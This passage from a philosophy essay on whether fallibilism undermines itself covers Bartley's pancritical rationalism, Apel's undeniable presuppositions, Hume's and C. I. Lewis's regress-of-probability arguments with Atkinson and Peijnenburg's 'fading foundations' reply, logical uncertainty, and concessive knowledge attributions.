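The first line holds as long as A counts as a position, and the second follows from it. The third holds too, because the critic can add the first two lines to whatever argument they have against B. Bartley himself used a shorter version of line 5, "if (B) is false, then (B) is true", which does not follow. If B is false then A is false, but A could be false without anyone being able to show it. The longer version avoids this mistake. Line 6 then follows only if "open to criticism" means "can be shown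 to be false".

With that meaning the argument is sound, but it does not produce a paradox. B is true and nobody can refute it, while A is false. These results are consistent, and the truth of B does not imply that B is false. Watkins made a similar argument in 1971 as a refutation and said that he was not accusing Bartley of paradox.

With that meaning, though, a critic does not need B. Nobody can show that a true position is false, so only false positions are open to criticism. A then implies that every position is false, including A itself and the position that whales are mammals. Bartley cannot have meant this, since he wanted people to keep the positions that survive criticism.

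Miloš Taliga pointed out in 2022 that "open to criticism" could instead mean "can be argued against". Suppose Ann argues that B is false. Her argument also counts against A, which shows that people can argue against A. B is therefore true, and Ann's argument fails. But people can argue against a claim without success, so B is still open to criticism in this sense, and A is not refuted. The paradox does not arise, and Cíntora grants Taliga the point.

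The weaker meaning makes A nearly trivial, because people can argue badly against anything. Popper's colleague Imre Lakatos complained that there was little point in calling every position criticizable without saying what the criticism might be.

Bartley instead blamed the paradox on self-reference, and hoped that logicians' methods for dealing with the liar paradox ("this sentence is false") would also remove this one. Post answered that whether people can criticise a claim depends on the knowledge and techniques they have at the time, as well as on truth and meaning.

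Post was right about this, and his point suggests a better solution than either of theirs. Bartley had described his view as a theory about people, not statements. Let A be the claim that Ann holds all her positions open to criticism, including A itself, and let B be the claim that she holds A open to criticism. Her brother can show that B is false by pointing out that she leaves the room whenever anyone questions her open-mindedness. He has then refuted A too, but it does not follow that Ann was holding A open. Her leaving the room is evidence that she wasn't. Line 4 therefore fails, and B is an ordinary claim about Ann that people can check. This reading also has more content than "people can argue against it", since many people do not hold all their positions open.

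### A sentence that means it is possibly false

Post also worked on a related formal argument, the modal liar, which replaces "false" in the liar's sentence with "possibly false". Let P be the sentence "P is possibly false", and let □P mean "P is necessarily true". A sentence is possibly false exactly when it is not necessarily true, so P is equivalent to ¬□P.

1. Suppose that P is false. Then P is not possibly false, so □P.
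2. What is necessarily true is true. So P is true, which contradicts the supposition. P is therefore true.
3. The first two lines prove P using only logic and the meaning of P. Whatever we can prove in this way is necessarily true. So □P.
4. But P is true, and it is equivalent to ¬□P. This contradicts line 3.

Besides ordinary logic, the derivation uses the equivalence between P and ¬□P, the rule that what is necessary is true, and the rule that theorems are necessary (necessitation). A fallibilist who reads □ as "certain" has already rejected necessitation. Without it, the argument stops at line 2, with the harmless result that P is true but not certain. Someone who reads □ as "could not have been otherwise" will find necessitation harder to give up, and may prefer to say that P, like the liar sentence, does not express a claim.

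Fallibilism does not have the structure of P anyway. If every belief may be false, then fallibilism, if anyone believes it, may be false. But the converse does not hold, because fallibilism could be false on account of some other belief, such as "I exist", that cannot be false. The first line of the derivation therefore fails for fallibilism. If fallibilism is false, it follows only that some belief cannot be false, not that fallibilism cannot be.

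### What counts as criticism?

Watkins's second objection was that some claims are too obviously true for anyone to criticise. One of his examples was a nineteen-word sentence stating that somebody had written a nineteen-word English sentence. A shorter sentence works equally well: "Somebody has written an English sentence of exactly ten words." Anyone who counts the words will see that it is true.

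As Lam reports, the British philosopher David Miller, a leading defender of Popper, answered that counting the words is a way of checking the sentence, and so of criticising it, even though the check will not find a mistake. This seems right, since teachers check correct sums as well as wrong ones.

Miller also gave his own reply to the argument from A and B. He distinguished positions, which people adopt, from mere statements, which follow from those positions whether or not anyone has thought about them. For example, Newton's theory of gravity implies that either it is raining or it is not. No experiment could refute that statement, but this is not a fault in Newton's theory. Miller said that B likewise follows from A without anyone having to adopt it, so B need not be open to criticism by itself.

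The reply does not work, because pancritical rationalists rely on B, the claim that their own view is open to criticism, to answer the fanatic who says "you too". Miller also needs a way to tell positions from mere statements that does not depend on which claims cause trouble.

Taliga's 2022 article instead offered a new definition, under which a claim is criticizable if and only if we can derive consequences from it to find out whether they conflict with values we prefer, such as truth over falsity or justice over injustice. Truths are criticizable under this definition because people can derive and examine their consequences. Moral principles and decisions are also criticizable.

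Cíntora accepts that the definition removes the paradox but thinks it lets in too much. He imagines a present-day creationist who reads Genesis as literal history, learns that much scientific evidence contradicts him, and adds a new hypothesis to explain away each piece of it. When someone objects to these extra hypotheses, he replies that he does not value simplicity and that he values agreement with the Bible most. He has compared the consequences of his belief with his preferred values and found no conflict, so it seems that Taliga must call him rational. Cíntora adds that a flat-earther could use the same defence, as could the emperor Caligula for his cruelty.

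In his 2026 reply, Taliga says he was defining "criticizable", not "rational". He calls inventing hypotheses to save a belief "fake criticism", because criticism aims to refute. Real criticism, he says, requires certain values, including objective truth, clarity, a willingness to admit that one may be wrong, and charity towards an opponent's argument. He compares these values to the rules of chess, which people have to follow if they want to play. He admits that he cannot justify them. He claims only that the creationist's values do badly under criticism, since protecting a belief from every objection makes it harder to learn anything.

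Taliga is right that a belief can be open to criticism without being rational. But his view now consists mostly of his list of values, and the creationist rejects some of them. Taliga answers the charge of begging the question by saying that it is a fault only in people who are trying to justify something, but the creationist can give the same answer.

The two men still behave differently. Taliga describes how he might give up one of his values. It might clash with his other values, or acting on it might defeat its purpose. The creationist, who has a new hypothesis ready for every objection, can't describe anything that would make him give up his reading of Genesis. We can therefore call him dogmatic without first agreeing on a list of values. But we need geology to show that he is wrong about the age of the Earth.

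### Arguing people out of argument

If everything is open to criticism, so is the practice of criticising. Bartley accepted this and compared it to a democracy that abolishes itself by a majority vote. A pancritical rationalist must be willing to listen to an argument for giving up arguments, and to act on it if it is good enough.

Hauptli (1991) argues in *A Dilemma for Bartley's Pancritical Rationalism* that pancritical rationalists can't tentatively accept a successful criticism of the critical attitude, even though their position requires them to accept every criticism tentatively. A rationalist who accepts this criticism and gives up the attitude no longer holds anything open, including the criticism. If she keeps the attitude so that she can go on examining the criticism, she has protected the attitude from it.

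The comparison with democracy suggests an answer, because a vote to abolish voting can be genuine even though no later vote can reverse it. Similarly, Ann can treat the criticism as tentative while she is deciding whether to accept it, and Bartley's theory doesn't apply to her after she has stopped being a rationalist. But Hauptli does show that this decision, unlike her others, would be hard to correct, which gives her a good reason to take her time.

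Logic is the harder case because all criticism uses it. A critic derives a false conclusion from a claim and infers that the claim, or some other premise, is false. If a claim and its negation could both be true, deriving the negation of a claim would not count against it. Bartley therefore conceded that critical argument presupposes a minimal logic, including the principle that contradictions are never true. In 1980 the philosopher A. A. Derksen asked how anyone could then be rationally argued out of believing in logic. Cíntora concludes that these basic rules are criticisable but not revisable, since anyone who criticises them has to assume them.

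Miller (2007), in *Overcoming the Justificationist Addiction*, thinks that this confuses two kinds of argument. Someone who assumes a claim in order to prove it has argued in a circle and achieved nothing. Someone who assumes a claim and derives a result that contradicts it has refuted it, and the refutation works *because* they assumed the claim. One of his examples is the absurd rule that any conclusion follows from any premise:

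1. Suppose that the rule is valid, and start from the truth that snow is white.
2. By the rule, infer that "snow is white" is false.
3. The rule also allows us to infer "snow is white" from "snow is white". By lines 1 and 2, that inference has a true premise and a false conclusion, which a valid rule never allows.
4. So if the rule is valid, it is not valid.

The critic has used the rule against itself. In other cases a critic can simply produce a counterexample. For example, a common mistake is to argue "if *p* then *q*; *q*; so *p*". Miller imagines someone who believes that the Amazon is the greatest river in every respect. This person will agree that if the Amazon is not the longest river in the world, it at least carries the most water. They will also agree that it carries the most water, but they will reject the conclusion that it is not the longest.

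Miller admits that his examples are incomplete. Line 4 is only the claim that the rule is invalid if it is valid. Concluding from this that the rule is invalid requires a further rule, which someone could also question. We also can't tell from a contradiction which of several rules is to blame for it.

Bartley thought the logical paradoxes show how people might be argued out of logic. In the liar paradox, rules that seem correct lead to a contradiction, and if nobody could resolve such contradictions, people would have a strong reason to distrust the rules. Logicians have proposed changes to nearly every rule involved. Graham Priest accepts that the liar sentence is both true and false, and he argues for this using a weaker logic in which a contradiction does not imply every conclusion.

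People can probably criticise each rule of logic by using other rules, or by using the rule against itself, but they cannot criticise all the rules together, because they would have nothing left to criticise them with. Bartley holds only that each rule is open to criticism, which does not imply that all of them are open to criticism at once.

### Apel's case for undeniable presuppositions

In Germany the main defender of this kind of rationalism was Hans Albert. He argued that anyone who looks for an ultimate foundation for knowledge faces three bad options:

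1. They can give a reason for every reason, and never finish.
2. They can argue in a circle.
3. They can stop at some point and refuse to give further reasons.

Albert named this the Münchhausen trilemma, after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. Sextus Empiricus had used much the same three options to argue for suspending judgement, but Albert concluded that people should give up the search for foundations and criticise their beliefs instead. He regarded a claim that someone exempts from further questions as a dogma, even if they call it self-evident. He argued that people can make themselves certain of any belief by protecting it from criticism, so certainty is no sign of truth.

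The philosopher Karl-Otto Apel attacked this programme in a German essay, which Norberto Smilg translated into Spanish as *El problema de la fundamentación filosófica última desde una pragmática trascendental* (1976). Apel accepted much of fallibilism, and agreed with Peirce that scientists may doubt any particular belief if they have a reason to, though they cannot doubt everything at once. But he took from Peirce and Wittgenstein the idea that doubt depends on certainty. A person who suspects that a thermometer is faulty has to trust something else, such as a second thermometer. Apel concluded that criticism cannot replace foundations, because every criticism needs some foundation.

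Apel thought that some certainties belong to argument as such and not just to one subject. He identified them by looking for performative contradictions, acts of assertion that conflict with what the speaker asserts, such as Ann saying "I do not exist". On his test, a claim is a presupposition of argument if nobody can deny it without contradicting themselves in the act and nobody can deduce it without assuming it. Kettner (2017), in *Argumentative Discourse*, describes this in terms of moves in a debate, where a speaker can neither successfully defend nor successfully doubt such a commitment without already endorsing it.

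Apel thought that the claims that would pass include the existence of the speaker, of a real world and of a community that could check what the speaker says. He added a minimal logic and the rules of an ideal discussion. In his view, this refutes Popper's claim that the choice of reason is irrational, because people who choose between reason and unreason already rely on the rules that make their choice intelligible. It also means that fallibilists must exempt these presuppositions from criticism. The exemption resembles the one that Antipater offered the Academics, but Apel gives a reason for its limits.

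Apel also believed that fallibilism, applied to itself, leads to a version of the liar paradox in which it is fallible if and only if it is not fallible. He did not derive this, and it does not follow, because a claim that may be false need not be false.

Albert can use the trilemma to answer the rest. Apel's case relies on claims about what people commit themselves to when they assert something, and critics can ask how he knows these claims. Any reasons he gives will start the trilemma again. Apel answered that the trilemma applies only to deducing sentences from other sentences, whereas he was reflecting on what he was doing when he argued. But people can also make mistakes when they reflect. Apel thought that Descartes and the philosopher Edmund Husserl had misunderstood their own certainty that they existed, because they overlooked its dependence on a shared language. He could have made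 a similar mistake about what he was doing when he argued.

### Undeniable, true and certain

In *Performative Inkonsistenz für Fallibilisten*, Rähme asks how much of Apel's method we can keep if we drop the demand for infallible foundations, which Rähme once defended. He examines the principle behind that demand: if an attempt to assert *p* leads to a performative contradiction, then *p* is false.

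The principle is not obvious, because an assertion can be both absurd and true, like Moore's sentence about dogs. Apel must also assume that people can assert every truth. Rähme refutes this assumption with an argument related to Fitch's. If *p* is a truth that nobody ever asserts, then "*p*, and nobody ever asserts that *p*" is true, but anyone who asserted it would make it false.

Rähme also separates local contradictions from global ones. If Ann says "I never assert anything", she contradicts herself, but her brother could say the same about her without contradiction, so her contradiction is no evidence that the claim is false. If she says "Nobody ever claims that anything is true", the problem does not depend on who is speaking. Assuming that to assert something is to claim that it is true, her statement is incompatible with anyone asserting anything.

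For global cases Rähme proposes a modest argument in place of Apel's:

1. Any attempt to assert *p* is globally inconsistent.
2. If so, nobody can assert *p*.
3. If *p* were true, somebody could assert it.
4. So *p* is false.

The argument is valid, but the third premise needs separate support for each *p*, and the first depends on a theory of assertion. Philosophers disagree about such theories and about whether a speaker must know what they assert. Rähme concludes that the argument can be good without giving anyone an infallible foundation.

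The argument is even shorter in global cases, where *p* is incompatible with anyone's asserting anything. People assert things all the time, so *p* is false. This is an ordinary inference from an observed fact and a claim about what assertion is. It shows only that *p* is in fact false, not that *p* had to be false, because there might have been no speakers.

"Nobody can deny it in argument" implies "it is true" only for claims that have to be true for an argument to take place, such as "somebody exists" or "somebody has asserted something". Much of Apel's list is different. Arguing may require people to *believe* that others can check what they say, or that their rules of logic are reliable, but this does not make these beliefs true. If Ann is arguing with her brother on the telephone, she cannot sensibly tell him that he isn't listening while expecting an answer, but it may still be true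 that he isn't, because the line may have gone dead.

The same is true of logic. If nobody could argue against a rule without using it, this would show that people depend on the rule, but not that the rule never leads from truth to falsehood. If it sometimes did, people might make mistakes without ever finding out. A fallibilist claims that any belief may be false, not that people will be able to discover every error.

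To be certain of a claim because it is undeniable, Ann would also have to be certain that it is undeniable. She has to work that out by thinking about assertion, and she could make a mistake. "Somebody has asserted something" may be certain anyway, for much the same reason that "I exist" may be. If so, it is one more candidate for the short list of exceptions that a cautious fallibilist already allows, and it supports very little else.

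Rähme's test can also settle whether fallibilists contradict themselves when they speak. Suppose Ann asserts that every belief, including this one, may be false. Her claim is consistent, both in itself and with her having asserted it. To find a performative contradiction, a critic must add the premise that whoever asserts something claims to be certain of it. That premise is stronger than the rule that people should assert only what they know, unless knowledge requires certainty, which fallibilists deny. A critic who relies on this premise is therefore assuming infallibilism rather than deriving it from the practice of argument.

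## Can every claim be merely probable?

People who call all knowledge tentative often mean that no claim is certain. Ann may be 99% sure that the library closes at six and 60% sure that it will rain, but on this view she is never entitled to be 100% sure of anything. Modern writers, unlike the Academics, usually treat degrees of certainty as probabilities between 0 and 1 that follow mathematical rules, and this creates a new problem. If Ann is only 90% sure of a claim, of her reason for it, of the reason behind that, and so on without end, it can seem that she should have no confidence left.

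### Hume's shrinking confidence

In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the philosopher David Hume wrote that the rules of arithmetic are certain, but the people who apply them make mistakes. A mathematician treats a newly proved result as merely probable, and becomes more confident after rechecking the proof and hearing that colleagues approve. For long accounts, merchants arrange the books so that errors will show up, rather than relying on a clerk's skill alone. Hume concluded that all knowledge "degenerates into probability".

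Hume then turned to probability. A sensible person corrects a first judgement by remembering how often they have been wrong. But the correction is also a judgement and could be wrong, so they need a third judgement to correct the second, and so on. He claimed that each new doubt must weaken the original evidence a little further, and that no finite quantity can survive endless reductions.

Suppose each step leaves Ann with 90% of the confidence she had before. After ten steps she has about 35% of her original confidence (0.9^10), and after fifty steps about 0.5%.

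Hume thought people would go on believing things because nature makes them judge just as it makes them breathe. After one or two corrections, he thought, the effort becomes so unnatural that further doubts have little effect. He took this to show that belief depends more on feeling than on thought. He also rejected the quick dismissal that if the skeptical argument is strong, reason has some authority after all, and if it is weak, nobody need worry about it. He replied that the skeptical argument starts with all of reason's authority and weakens itself as much as it weakens reason, until both disappear. This resembles Sextus's comparison with fire.

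Most readers have thought the shrinking argument is bad. *Scepticism with regard to Reason* quotes the philosopher David Stove, who called it "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius". One fault is mathematical, since a quantity can be reduced endlessly without approaching zero. If Ann loses a quarter of her confidence at the first step, a ninth of what remains at the second, a sixteenth at the third, and so on through the square numbers, she always keeps more than half. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017) report in *Fading Foundations* that the logician W. V. Quine made this kind of objection in his 1946 lectures on Hume. But the objection works only if the doubts get smaller quickly enough. If each doubt removes a tenth of her remaining confidence, multiplying does bring it toward zero, so the more important question is whether Ann should be multiplying at all.

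### Lewis against Reichenbach

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis used a similar multiplication for a different purpose. In *Mind and the World Order* (1929) he held that all knowledge of nature is only probable, but that nothing can be probable unless something is certain. For Lewis, the certainties were sense data, the immediate contents of a person's experience. He argued that "A is probable" is short for "A is probable given B". If B is only probable, it depends on some C, and the probability of A is the product of the probabilities along the chain. Lewis concluded that unless the chain ends in a certainty, the probability of A must be zero.

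The German philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach objected to Lewis's view in a letter of July 1930, and the two argued about it for more than twenty years. In 1938 Reichenbach described human knowledge as "an elastic net of probability relations, floating in open space". Lewis thought probabilities could not support each other in this way and would "all fall flat" unless some could stand alone.

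In 1948 Bertrand Russell made the same argument as Lewis, apparently independently. Reichenbach wrote to him in March 1949 to point out a mistake in the multiplication, and Russell admitted it within a month. Lewis and Reichenbach both spoke at a meeting of the American Philosophical Association in December 1951. In the published version of his paper, however, Lewis doubted that the correction would help, and said Reichenbach would have to prove that an endless chain of probabilities can converge on a value other than zero.

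Reichenbach died in April 1953 without having published such a proof. He cut the chain short with a guess, which he called a "posit". In *Philosophical Foundations of Probability*, he explains that a posit is a statement people treat as true without knowing that it is, as they do when they place a bet. In *Reichenbach's Posits Reposited* (2008), Atkinson and Peijnenburg showed that he did not need a posit to answer Lewis, because the value of an endless chain is easy to calculate.

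### What the multiplication leaves out

Suppose Ann expects her brother at dinner because he was planning to catch the five o'clock train. If he caught it, there is a 90% chance that he will come. If he missed it, the chance is only 30%, because he would have to find a lift. Ann is 90% sure that he caught the train.

The probability that he caught the train *and* will come to dinner is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The probability that he missed the train but will come anyway is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. The total probability that he will come is therefore 0.84.

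In general, let *a* be the probability of a claim if its support holds, *b* its probability if the support fails, and *q* the probability that the support holds. The probability *p* of the claim is then

*p* = *aq* + *b*(1 − *q*) = *b* + (*a* − *b*)*q*.

Lewis and Russell left out the term *b*(1 − *q*). With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.3, the rule becomes *p* = 0.3 + 0.6*q*.

Now suppose that the support has a support of its own, and so on without end, with the same two numbers at every link. If the probability settles at some value *x*, adding one more link must leave it unchanged:

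1. *x* = 0.3 + 0.6*x*.
2. So 0.4*x* = 0.3.
3. So *x* = 0.75.

The general formula is *x* = *b*/(1 − *a* + *b*), which here is 0.3/(1 − 0.9 + 0.3).

Subtracting 0.75 from both sides of the rule gives *p* − 0.75 = 0.6(*q* − 0.75). Each link therefore reduces the distance from 0.75 to six tenths of what it was, so the probability settles at 0.75. After ten links, starting from a certain truth rather than a certain falsehood changes the probability by only 0.6^10, or about 0.006.

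| Number of links | Multiplying by 0.9 each time | Correct rule, starting from a certain truth | Correct rule, starting from a certain falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.840 | 0.480 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.804 | 0.588 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.769 | 0.692 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.752 | 0.745 |
| 20 | 0.122 | 0.750 | 0.750 |

Atkinson and Peijnenburg call this effect "fading foundations". Their example is a bacterium that has a certain trait with probability 0.99 if its mother had it, and 0.02 if she did not. If the line of ancestors goes back forever, the probability that the bacterium has the trait is 0.02/0.03, or two thirds. The starting point matters for much longer here, because each generation reduces its influence by only 3%. After a hundred generations, it can still shift the probability by almost 0.05.

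This meets Lewis's challenge, because he argued that an endless chain of support would be absurd whether or not anyone had one. It does not show that any human belief actually has such a chain.

### When a chain does sink to zero

The correct rule takes an average of *a* and *b*, so its result always lies between them. Ann's confidence that her brother will come to dinner therefore cannot fall below 0.3, however long the chain of grounds behind his train journey. In *Probability without certainty*, Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2005) make the general point that if a claim has some chance of being true with its ground and some chance without it, its probability is above zero.

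Multiplying the probabilities is correct when *b* is zero at every link, meaning that no claim in the chain could be true without its support. A letter that passes through ten couriers, each with a 0.9 chance of delivering it to the next, arrives with a probability of about 0.35. If the line of couriers were endless, the probability would be zero. Most beliefs are different because they can be true even when the reasons for them are mistaken.

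Lewis has a better case when the links are like deductions. If each claim is certain to be true when its support is true and certain to be false when its support is false, then every claim in the chain has the same probability, but the links do not determine what it is. The links also do not determine the claim's probability if *a* approaches 1 and *b* approaches 0 quickly enough along the chain. In one of Atkinson and Peijnenburg's examples, the probability of the claim in a very long chain is about 0.375 plus half the probability of the most distant support. It therefore still depends on that support and could be anywhere from 0.375 to 0.875.

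Even then, the chain's starting point needs only a probability, not the certainty Lewis asked for. If the most distant support has a probability of 0.8, the claim has a probability of about 0.775.

### Doubting one's own estimate

Lewis was concerned with reasons for a claim, and Hume with doubts about one's own judgement. Those doubts need not lower the original estimate of the claim's probability.

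Suppose a bag contains two coins. One lands heads 80% of the time, and the other always lands heads. Ann takes one without looking and is about to toss it. She should be 90% confident of heads, the average of 80% and 100%. Yet she does not know the coin's real chance of landing heads, and she is sure that it is not 90%. Her uncertainty about the real chance does not change her estimate, because the real chance is equally likely to be 10 percentage points above it or 10 below.

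A person who checks her own record can find a reason to lower an estimate. If she has said "I'm 90% sure" a hundred times and been right only eighty times, she should probably lower her estimate to about 80%. She can then doubt whether the record is a good guide, but if her real success rate is as likely to be 85% as 75%, her best estimate is still 80%. Hume was right that a person can always ask for another check, but he assumed that every check would show the previous estimate to be too high.

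His assumption also produces numbers that cannot be probabilities. Suppose Ann gives rain a probability of 0.7 and no rain a probability of 0.3. These must add up to 1, because it will either rain or not. If doubt about her judgement removes a tenth of each, they become 0.63 and 0.27, which add up to only 0.9. After ten such reductions, they are about 0.24 and 0.10.

A defender could say that Hume meant the force of the evidence, not the probability of the claim. He wrote that the argument should end in a "total suspense of judgment", which suggests that Ann's 0.9 should drift towards 0.5 rather than zero. But this drift would also require every check to reveal an error in the same direction. If the argument is faulty in both forms, Hume did not need a special theory of belief to explain why nobody follows it.

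Nicholas Rescher raised another version of the worry in 2010. He thought that if Ann can only ever say that the probability is 0.9 that the probability is 0.9 that the probability of rain is 0.9, and so on, she knows effectively nothing about rain. Atkinson and Peijnenburg answer that Rescher leaves out half the information she needs, namely what to expect if an estimate is wrong. If the probability is 0.3 whenever the estimate above it fails, the calculation is the same as for a chain of reasons, and the answer is again 0.75. If the probability still averages 0.9 when the estimate is wrong, as it did with the two coins, the answer stays at 0.9.

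Some philosophers have thought that probabilities of probabilities make no sense. To show that they do make sense, Atkinson and Peijnenburg imagine two machines that make coins with different biases, and an assistant who mixes the coins in a pile. The bias of a coin from a third machine determines what share of the pile comes from the first machine. Further machines can determine the shares at higher levels in the same way, so each probability in the series describes something people could build.

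A fallibilist can therefore be 95% sure that no claim is certain, and be unsure whether 95% is the right figure, without having to keep lowering it.

### Are the links certain?

Ann used 0.9 and 0.3 to calculate 0.75. A critic can object that she has only moved the certainty from the start of the chain to its links.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg reply that these numbers differ from the basic beliefs Lewis wanted. Ann can use them to judge what to expect *if* something else is true, but not to establish that anything is true. They usually come from observation, as when a biologist counts how many daughters of bacteria with a trait have it too. This also explains how a chain with no starting point can have some connection with the world. A fairy tale about an inherited power to turn princes into frogs could contain exactly the same numbers as a study of bacteria, but the tale's numbers would not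 come from observation.

People can also question the numbers, for example by replacing each one with a range. If *a* is between 0.85 and 0.95, and *b* is between 0.2 and 0.4, an endless chain with the same values at every link gives a probability between 0.57 and 0.89. Another way is to treat each number as a claim that needs its own support, which turns the chain into a branching network. Atkinson and Peijnenburg find that in such networks, too, foundations contribute less support the more distant they are.

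If the critic asks whether Ann is certain of the ranges, or of the numbers further out in the network, she can say no. She has to use some numbers to calculate anything, but she does not have to be certain of them, just as a premise that may be false can still be a good reason. Lewis claimed that something must be *certain*, but the objection shows only that a calculation must start from something.

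Atkinson and Peijnenburg do not mind if somebody calls the links a new kind of foundation. They say they are arguing with people who think knowledge needs certain or basic beliefs, not with a determined skeptic. A skeptic who doubts that anyone has ever counted bacteria would not accept their numbers.

### A number is not yet a reason

Podlaskowski and Smith (2014), in *Probabilistic regresses and the availability problem for infinitism*, raise a different objection. Infinitism, which Peter Klein defends, is the view that a justified belief needs an endless chain of reasons that never repeats. Klein admits that nobody can go through the whole chain, but he requires each reason to be available to the person if they need it. Podlaskowski and Smith argue that being able to calculate a probability for the chain does not make its reasons available.

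They imagine Carl, who is brilliant at calculating probabilities but cannot understand certain concepts. Someone gives him a list of reasons and a separate list of their probabilities, without telling him that the lists correspond. Carl can work out the probability of the final belief, but he does not understand some of the reasons for it. He seems clearly unjustified in holding the belief.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg agree about Carl. They hold that justifying a belief by probable reasons involves some calculation, at least in principle, but they don't claim that calculation is enough. They add that a person needs only a few reasons, because the distant ones make little difference. With the numbers 0.9 and 0.3, five links bring Ann within 0.08 of the right answer, whatever lies further back. She needs ten to get within 0.01, and if she cannot keep ten reasons in mind, she has to settle for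 less accuracy.

Podlaskowski and Smith had already considered the proposal that distant reasons need not be available. They replied that something unavailable to a person is not one of that person's reasons, so on this proposal nobody has an endless chain of reasons. This is a serious problem for infinitism but matters much less to a fallibilist, who needs no endless chain. The fallibilist wants to know only whether a belief can have decent support when none of the reasons for it is certain. Ann's five reasons can provide that support, even if the fifth is only probable.

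Whether a probability of 0.75 makes Ann's belief justified depends on how justification is defined. Bewersdorf (2014), in *Infinitism and probabilistic justification*, examines three ways of defining justification by probability and asks how far each supports the claim that an endless chain can justify a belief. Ann's chain falls short if a justified belief must have a probability above 0.8, but it succeeds if each claim only has to make the next one more probable. Atkinson and Peijnenburg say only that a reason must make a belief more probable and that justification also requires something else, which they do not try to identify.

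### Truths of logic

The mathematics used to answer Lewis includes some certainties. The standard axioms of probability, which the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1933, give every logical truth a probability of 1. They therefore contradict the claim that nothing has a probability of 1, much as the rule of necessitation contradicted the claim that nothing is certain. Ann's calculation used one of these certainties at every step, because the weights *q* and 1 − *q* add up to 1 only because the support for a claim must either hold or fail.

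Reichenbach did not make every claim merely probable either. His probability logic replaces the values "true" and "false" with probabilities, but every tautology of ordinary logic keeps a probability of 1. He also kept the rule that people may assert only sentences with a probability of 1. Someone who thinks rain is 70% likely must therefore assert roughly "rain, to degree 0.7" instead of "rain". That sentence has a probability of 1 if 0.7 is correct. None of this helps Lewis much, since his argument was about knowledge of nature and he treated mathematics separately.

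The probability axioms pose a difficulty for fallibilists because they treat logical truths that are hard to work out the same way as obvious ones. Suppose Ann multiplies 1,234 by 567 on paper and gets 699,678. She knows that she gets about one in twenty such calculations wrong, so it seems reasonable for her to be about 95% sure of her answer. But if we count arithmetic as part of logic, the axioms require her to give "1,234 × 567 = 699,678" a probability of 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, even before she does the calculation.

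The 95% probability applies to the equation as well as to the claim "Ann's answer is right", even though the equation is in fact correct. Ann can see that her answer is 699,678. If she were also certain that this is the product, she would have to be certain, rather than 95% confident, that her answer is right.

Hume thought that even the simplest sums are only probable. If every addition were certain, he argued, a long column of them would be certain too, and nobody thinks it is. Small risks of error do add up, as with the many claims in a long book. But people also go wrong in long sums by losing their place, which cannot happen with 2 + 2, so mistakes in long sums do not show that the shortest ones are uncertain.

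Since the 1960s, philosophers and mathematicians have developed models of reasoners who have not worked out all the consequences of what they believe. In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed replacing what is logically possible with what is possible as far as the person knows. Many answers are possible in this sense before Ann does her multiplication, and she can divide her confidence among them. Hacking observed that someone can know that *p* and that if *p* then *q* without knowing that *q*, because they have never put the two together. His reasoner still gives a probability of 1 to whatever they know, which is awkward for anyone who thinks that knowledge falls short of certainty.

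Daniel Garber suggested in 1983 that a scientist can be unsure whether a theory implies a certain result. In his model, "the theory implies the result" counts as a simple claim with its own probability, which the scientist can raise after finding a proof. Simple tautologies such as "it is raining or it is not" keep a probability of 1.

The most developed model is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016. They describe a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them every day, while another process gradually lists proved sentences. The probabilities work like prices in a betting market. The main requirement is that no trader limited to reasonably fast calculations can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. They showed that such a procedure exists, and that its probabilities approach 1 for every provable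 sentence and 0 for every disprovable sentence.

Before then, intermediate probabilities can be reasonable. If there is no quick way to predict some very distant digits of π, for example, the procedure learns to give each possible value a probability of about 10%. It can also handle sentences about its own probabilities, such as "today's probability for this sentence is below 50%". If the probability is below 50%, the sentence is true, so the probability looks too low. If it is 50% or above, the sentence is false, so the probability looks too high. With one such sentence for each day, the probabilities approach 50%.

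In these models, Ann can be 95% sure of a multiplication that is in fact correct. The models do not support the claim that nothing has a probability of 1, because Hacking assigns 1 to what a person knows, Garber assigns it to simple tautologies, and in logical induction the probabilities of theorems approach 1.

A fallibilist could go further and give up the axiom. Suppose Ann gives rain a probability of 0.50 and no rain 0.49, keeping 0.01 for the possibility that something is wrong with logic. A bookmaker can then buy two tickets from her at prices she considers fair, one that pays £1 if it rains and one that pays £1 if it does not. He pays 99p in total and collects £1 whether or not it rains. Philosophers usually treat a guaranteed loss as a sign of irrationality, but Ann's loss is guaranteed only if exactly one ticket must pay, which she doubts. The argument therefore does not refute her,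 though she now needs other rules for calculating probabilities.

Ann's simpler option is to keep the axioms and remember that they are a model. A surveyor can measure a garden using plane geometry without believing that the Earth is flat. In the same way, Ann can assign a probability of 1 to "it is raining or it is not" without being certain that the axioms are the right way to measure confidence. Her doubt about the axioms then has no probability within the model. Every claim could still be less than certain, even though some claims have a probability of 1.

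## Can you know something and admit that you might be wrong?

Ann hears drumming on the kitchen roof, sees drops on the window and correctly concludes that it is raining. But a neighbour's garden sprinkler would sound and look much the same, so she tells her brother, "I know that it is raining, but it might not be."

Concessive knowledge attributions are sentences that claim knowledge and then concede a possibility of error. Dougherty and Rysiew, in *Clarity about Concessive Knowledge Attributions*, give their form as "S knows that *p*, but it's possible that *q*", where *q* entails that *p* is false. A listener would probably ask the speaker to make up their mind. If such sentences contradict themselves, "tentative knowledge" may be a contradiction in terms, even if fallibilism is consistent when applied to itself.

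David Lewis (1996), in *Elusive knowledge*, made the best-known case for this worry. (C. I. Lewis, who argued with Reichenbach, was a different philosopher.) He wrote that fallible knowledge "just sounds contradictory", and begged contented fallibilists to listen again to the words "He knows, yet he has not eliminated all possibilities of error." The route from this odd sound to skepticism is short:

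1. "I know that it is raining, but it might not be" sounds contradictory.
2. The simplest explanation is that it is contradictory.
3. So Ann knows that it is raining only if she can eliminate every possibility in which it is not.
4. She cannot eliminate them all. There could be a sprinkler, a drug in the tap water or a demon.
5. So she does not know that it is raining, and much the same goes for nearly everything else that people think they know.

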